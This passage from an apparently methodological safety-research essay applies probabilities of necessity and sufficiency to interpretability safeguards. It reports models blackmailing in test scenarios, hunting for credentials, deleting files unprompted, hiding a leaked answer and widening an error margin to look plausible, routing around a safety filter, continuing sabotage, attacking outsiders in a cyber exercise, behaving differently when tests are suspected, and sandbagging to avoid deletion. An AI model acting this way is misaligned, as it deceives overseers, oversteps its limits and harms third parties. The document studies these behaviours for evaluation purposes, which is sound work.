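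The unaltered model used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" direction raised the rate, and adding the "calm" direction lowered it. The first result concerns sufficiency, because desperation can produce blackmail in runs that would otherwise have had none. The second concerns necessity, but it tests a lack of calm as the cause rather than desperation. To measure the PN of desperation, a researcher would have to remove the "desperate" direction from runs that end in blackmail.

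With a baseline blackmail rate of 22%, even a modest fall would be informative. If added calm cut the rate to 11%, at least half of the original cases of blackmail would have depended on the lack of calm. If it cut the rate to 2%, at least 91% of them would have. If added desperation raised the rate to 61%, its probability of sufficiency (PS) would be between 0.50 and 0.78.

*Gemotions* repeats the blackmail test on Google's Gemma 4, with a much higher baseline of 86%. We calculated the ranges in the table from its published rates. The cause is the steering in the first two rows and the lack of added calm in the third. The researchers decided which runs to steer, so there is no confounding.

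| Intervention | Blackmail rate | PNS | PN | PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add desperation | 89% | 0.03–0.14 | 0.03–0.16 | 0.21–1 |
| Subtract calm | 91% | 0.05–0.14 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.36–1 |
| Add calm | 82% | 0.04–0.18 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.22–1 |

The upper limits on PN are the most useful to a developer. At this strength, adding calm would have prevented at most 21% of the blackmails. The data barely constrain PS because so few runs are free of blackmail before calm is added. Sampling error also matters, since the researchers would need about 640 runs in each condition to bring the 95% margin on a four-point fall in the blackmail rate down to four points.

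The effect of a third emotion, "anger", depends on how the outcome is defined. In Anthropic's experiment, a moderate amount of it increased blackmail. At high strengths, the model instead revealed the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to blackmail the executive with. Strong anger prevents the outcome if that is defined as "blackmail", but may not if it is defined as "harmful use of the affair". A researcher who measures PN for misconduct should therefore read the altered runs and count any harmful substitute as misconduct.

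### Features that push in both directions

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 report on its safety tests of that model, describes a feature that is harder to fit into the definitions. In one session, the model lacked the credentials for a task and searched the computer's memory for them while a feature that the researchers labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Subtracting the feature reduced the searching, and the model worked on the task by ordinary means. Adding more of it also reduced the searching, because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

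The researchers suggest that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong. At low levels it makes the action more likely to come up, and at high levels it triggers a refusal.

In a hypothetical example, a model searches for credentials in 80% of runs at the feature's natural level, 20% with the feature subtracted and 30% with a large amount added. Comparing the natural level with subtraction gives a PN of at least 0.75. Comparing subtraction with addition gives an average effect of only 10 percentage points, and a reader might conclude that the feature hardly matters. A researcher who wants PN should therefore compare the natural state with removal, and treat strong steering as a separate cause.

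The same card reports a larger experiment on destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. The researchers took transcripts of real coding sessions, cut each one just before the destructive action, and sampled new continuations. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or a perfectionist persona had the opposite effect. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought, so the observational evidence is consistent with the experimental evidence.

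The published effect for each group of directions is the rate of destructive actions under positive steering minus the rate under negative steering. This difference can't separate necessity from sufficiency. A gap of 20 points could come entirely from destructive actions caused by adding the direction, or entirely from those prevented by subtracting it. Publishing the unsteered rate alongside the other two would show how much each contributed.

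Anthropic also found that steering the same feature often had different effects at different points in post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. The researchers found no clear link between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activity changed during those stages. A PN therefore applies only to the version of the model on which it was measured, and a developer who uses PN to justify a safeguard should measure it again after each round of training. Most of these experiments used earlier versions of Mythos Preview, so their results may not hold for the version that Anthropic released.

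### Rare events

Suppose a researcher has 30 runs in which a deception feature was active and the model deceived someone. Suppressing the feature stops the deception in 24 of them, so PN is 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.90. Thirty cases are too few to show whether a safeguard that suppresses the feature would fail in one case in ten or in more than one in three. Narrowing the interval to about five points either way would take roughly 250 cases.

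Even 30 cases can be hard to find. When the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether models sabotage safety research, it found no unprompted sabotage. It then gave models transcripts in which sabotage had already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. An earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and also found no confirmed sabotage.

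The table shows how many runs a researcher would need, on average, to see 30 cases.

| Behaviour | Rate | Runs for 30 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail by the early Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 136 |
| Continued sabotage, Mythos Preview | 7% | 429 |
| Continued sabotage, Opus 4.6 | 3% | 1,000 |
| Certain unwanted actions by Mythos 5.1 in monitored use | below 0.01% | over 300,000 |

The last row comes from Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1, which found no long-horizon strategic deception. PN is undefined for this kind of deception because there are no cases to condition on.

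Artificial scenarios are the obvious way to get more cases, but they change what PN measures. If sabotage is already under way in the transcripts, PN measures whether a feature is needed to keep it going, and a different feature might have started it.

Real incidents are too few to give a precise estimate. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations. If suppressing some feature had prevented seven of those nine incidents, the confidence interval for the probability of necessity (PN) would run from 0.45 to 0.94. If it had prevented all nine, the lower bound would still be only 0.70.

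Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet. Because the four cases share an origin, they may provide little more evidence than a single case would.

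Resampling from just before the decision, as Anthropic did for the destructive actions, helps with part of this. Hundreds of continuations from one saved transcript would show precisely how a feature affected that decision. But they would all come from the same incident, so the uncertainty about other incidents would be as large as before.

### Judging what the model believed

A false statement is deceptive only if the speaker had reason to think it false. Anyone labelling transcripts therefore has to judge what the model believed, and mistakes in that judgement add to the ordinary judge errors discussed earlier.

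Sometimes the transcript is enough to show whether a model was deceptive. In one session in the Mythos Preview card, the model had instructions not to read certain database records. It accidentally wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened the margin of error so that it would look, in the words of its written reasoning, "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active during the search, but features related to cheating became active once the answer appeared.

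In one less clear case, a safety filter stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, so the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for policy violation and secrecy were active, but a second tool, which translates activations into text, described the model as treating this workaround as legitimate. To reconcile the two results, Anthropic suggests that the features tracked the act of getting around a check without representing it as wrong. Another reader could reasonably label the same transcript deceptive.

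Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, faced a harder version of this problem when they recreated the UK incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A judge could classify the same run as a factual mistake or as knowing harm, depending on which statement the judge takes to be Mythos 5's belief. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence of misalignment in either case.

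The labelling rule can change PN substantially. Suppose a stricter standard for belief excludes 10 of the 30 deceptions in the earlier example. If all 10 were among the 24 that suppression reversed, PN falls to 14/20, or 0.70. If the 10 include all six that suppression did not reverse, PN rises to 1.

The measure becomes circular if a researcher counts a false statement as deception only when the deception feature is active. A researcher might adopt this rule because they take the feature to reveal what the model believes. But suppressing the feature then removes every deception by definition, so PN is 1 even if the model goes on making the same false statements. The evidence for belief must be independent of the component under test. A researcher could ask the model the same factual question in a separate conversation, although the results of Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the two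 answers may not match.

### Models that suspect a test

Researchers measure PN in tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so researchers can't rely on the model's text to show in which runs it suspected a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports more broadly that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

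The Mythos Preview card compares tests with ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated audits, excluding scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring, and in seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) in internal coding sessions. These rates are rough because the tool that translates activations into text can produce false details, but error is unlikely to explain all of the 25-fold difference.

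Suppose suppressing a deception feature stops 90% of the deceptions that occur when the model suspects a test, and 50% of the others. If suspicion is present in 90% of the deceptions in a test set, PN in that set is 0.86. In ordinary use, where suspicion is rare, PN is close to 0.50. If the test set contains 30 deceptions, only about three would come from runs without suspicion, too few for the researcher to notice that suppression works less often in those runs.

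Test awareness can also be the cause under study. Its PN is the share of a model's good behaviour in tests that would disappear if the model did not suspect a test, which a reviewer would want to know. The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports that internal readouts tied test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how behaviour would have changed without that awareness.

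Some experiments come closer. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a test in which covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed test-aware reasoning from a model's written thoughts, and fell when they inserted such reasoning into transcripts that lacked it. The effect was clear but incomplete, and one proposed explanation is that deleting the visible reasoning leaves some awareness in the activations.

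Anthropic's researchers built directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and behaving differently when observed, and subtracted each one from the activations of an early version of Mythos Preview during audits. Misbehaviour rose moderately. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. If a reviewer counts only scores of 5 or more as deception, the subtraction produced none, and its PNS in that sample is 0. This is mildly reassuring, but the subtraction may not have removed all the awareness, even though the researchers used about the strongest steering that kept the model's output normal.

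The simplest experiment changes only the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. We calculated the last two columns.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line | Cheating runs the line would have stopped | Honest runs that depended on the line |
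|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% | 79–100% | 29–37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% | 7–82% | 9–100% |

The ranges for Fable 5.2 are narrow enough to use. In about a third of the runs where the model had the line and stayed honest, it would have cheated without the line. For Fable 5.1, the average effect is only four points. The rates are consistent with the line having little effect, but also with it changing the outcome in many runs in both directions. Recording how the model behaves on each of many different tasks, with and without the line, would narrow the range.

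The study covers one environment, and peralice calls it tentative. Some runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating looked at first like the grader's mistakes, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. A researcher who trusted the first impression would have left real deceptions out of the count.

### What a reviewer can use for deception

A reviewer needs PN to decide whether suppressing a feature is an adequate safeguard. Overestimating PN is more dangerous than underestimating it. An overestimate leads the developer to rely on a safeguard that lets deceptions through. The developer may also be monitoring the feature it has suppressed, and so see nothing. An underestimate leads the developer to discard a safeguard that works or to add unnecessary ones. The reviewer should therefore plan around the lower end of the interval, which is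 0.63 in the example with 30 cases, or around a still lower value if suspicion of testing was common.

PS measures how often a model that is now honest would deceive someone if the feature became active. This matters if further training might strengthen the feature, or if users might bring the model into situations that activate it. In these cases an underestimate would do more harm than an overestimate, so the upper end of the range deserves more attention.

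PNS is the least useful of the three probabilities for rare behaviour because, as with refusals in ordinary traffic, nearly all of its value comes from PS. Suppose the feature is active and the model deceives in 0.01% of all runs, with a PN of 0.8, while the feature is inactive and the model is honest in 99% of runs, with a PS of 0.2. PNS is then about 0.198, and it would still round to 0.198 if PN were zero.

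None of the three measures how well the feature would work as an alarm. That depends on the share of deceptions during which it is active (recall) and the share of its activations that accompany a deception (precision). An alarm could still be valuable, because the model's text may show no sign of deception. In Anthropic's emotion experiments, added desperation increased cheating on programming tasks, sometimes with calm, methodical reasoning and no visible sign of pressure.

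### Turning a capability score into an outcome

Tests of harmful capabilities usually produce scores. Before calculating PN, a researcher has to decide which score counts as having the capability.

The biological tests of Mythos 5.2 show how unclear this can be. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams worked on research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the previous model's exercise. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its next biological threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

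No team reached a feasibility score of 5. If that is the threshold, there are no successes to explain, so PN is undefined for every component of the model. At a threshold of 3, PN may be calculable, but it would apply to help with plans that the graders considered barely feasible.

The exercise also produced a kind of necessity estimate for the model as a whole. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants (81%, with an interval of 57% to 93%) said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. This estimate rests on participants' opinions about how they would have done without the model, rather than on paired runs, because nobody can attempt the same task twice from the same state of knowledge.

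When the outcome is whether a model's overall score passes a threshold, the choice of threshold can change the probability of necessity (PN) from 0 to 1. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of hazardous-knowledge questions correctly, and 55% after a researcher ablates a component. The component's PN is 0 if the pass mark is 50%, because the model passes both times, and 1 if the pass mark is 70%, because the model passes only with the component intact.

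Treating each question as a case avoids the jump, and the same two rates then give a PN between 0.31 and 0.56. Multiple-choice questions also distort PN, because a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. Even a component that holds everything the model knows would have a PN of only about 0.75, which a reviewer could mistake for partial removal. If we correct both scores for guessing and assume that the ablation never adds knowledge, the estimate in the example rises from 0.31 to 0.45.

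Questions about single facts can also understate the effect of ablation on a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps, errors are independent, and the intact model gets each step right 95% of the time. It completes the task in 60% of attempts. If ablation lowers the success rate per step to 80%, the model completes the task in 11% of attempts. The PN is at least 0.16 for a single step and at least 0.82 for the whole task. Ablation would reduce the success rate less for people who can check their work and repeat failed steps.

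We think a threshold is easiest to justify when it is based on the harm. A reviewer could ask experts how much help someone with ordinary training would need to complete a dangerous step, and set the threshold at that level before the ablation. The reviewer could also report PN at a lower threshold.

### Necessity under different prompting

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning everything a tester does to draw out the model's best performance. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested. This restriction is serious for capabilities. The table gives invented results for one component under three kinds of prompting.

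| Prompting | Correct, intact | Correct, component removed | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60% | 6% | 0.90–1 |
| Question with worked examples | 70% | 35% | 0.50–0.93 |
| Question with reference material | 80% | 64% | 0.20–0.45 |

The component might store facts that the model needs when the prompt contains no reference material. If the prompt includes such material, the model can get some of the facts there and work out the rest using its general ability to read and reason. A paper that tested only prompts without reference material could truthfully report a PN of at least 0.90. A reviewer would be wrong to conclude from this that the capability was gone, because someone who wanted to misuse the model would not limit themselves to those prompts.

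Averaging the three rows would hide the problem. A reviewer should look at the lowest PN under any realistic kind of prompting, and at the highest success rate that remains after removal, which is 64% here. That success rate depends only on the ablated model, so it can be measured without calculating PN.

A model can also score poorly on questions it knows how to answer. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. If an ablation triggers this kind of underperformance, or makes the model refuse, the score falls while the knowledge stays in place. The component then appears necessary for the capability, although it only affects whether the model shows it. Separating refusals from wrong answers is a first check. Testing the model on equally difficult harmless questions helps with the remaining cases,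 because a drop on both sets suggests a more general change.

### Localising and removing hazardous knowledge

Developers who want to remove dangerous knowledge first have to find where the model stores it. The earlier results for harmless skills suggest that where a model stores a skill varies a good deal. Removing five attention heads was enough to damage one Llama model's mathematical ability, but Li and Subramani found that different examples of a task mostly relied on different neurons.

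If hazardous knowledge is spread across many neurons in the same way, any small component will have a high PN for a few facts and a PN near zero for the field as a whole. A single PN for "dangerous biology" would then understate the component's importance for those few facts and overstate it for the rest. Reporting PN by topic would show which knowledge the removal affected, and it would be sensible to include related harmless topics. A component with a PN of 0.90 for hazardous questions and 0.85 for ordinary microbiology mostly stores general microbiology, so removing it would hinder students and doctors nearly as much as it would hinder an attacker.

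The removal may not last, even if PN is high. An ablation applied while the model runs leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it offers no protection against people who have a copy of the model and can run it without the ablation. A developer can instead alter the weights, but PN describes the altered model only at the time of the test. Suppose the intact model answers 60% of the questions and the altered one answers 3%, which gives a PN of at least 0.95. If later training brings the altered model back to 48%, the lower limit falls to 0.20. Anthropic found that features change their effects during post-training, which is a reason to expect some change in PN even when nobody is trying to restore the knowledge. Developers should therefore run the test after all planned training, and those who intend to release the weights should repeat it after the kinds of further training that users are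 likely to do.

In a model that lacks the capability, PS is the share of failed tasks that would succeed if someone restored one component. A high PS means that restoring this component alone would largely bring the capability back, so the removal depends on keeping it out. PNS, calculated on a fixed set of tasks, shows how much of the whole set depends on the component, which helps a developer choose which of several components to remove.

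For capabilities, overestimating PN is again the more serious error, by a wider margin than for deception. A developer who discovers that a model still deceives people can usually withdraw it or add monitoring, but one who publishes a model's weights in the mistaken belief that it lacks dangerous knowledge can't recall them. Underestimating PN may delay a release or lead the developer to remove more than necessary, which hinders legitimate researchers, but the developer can correct this later.
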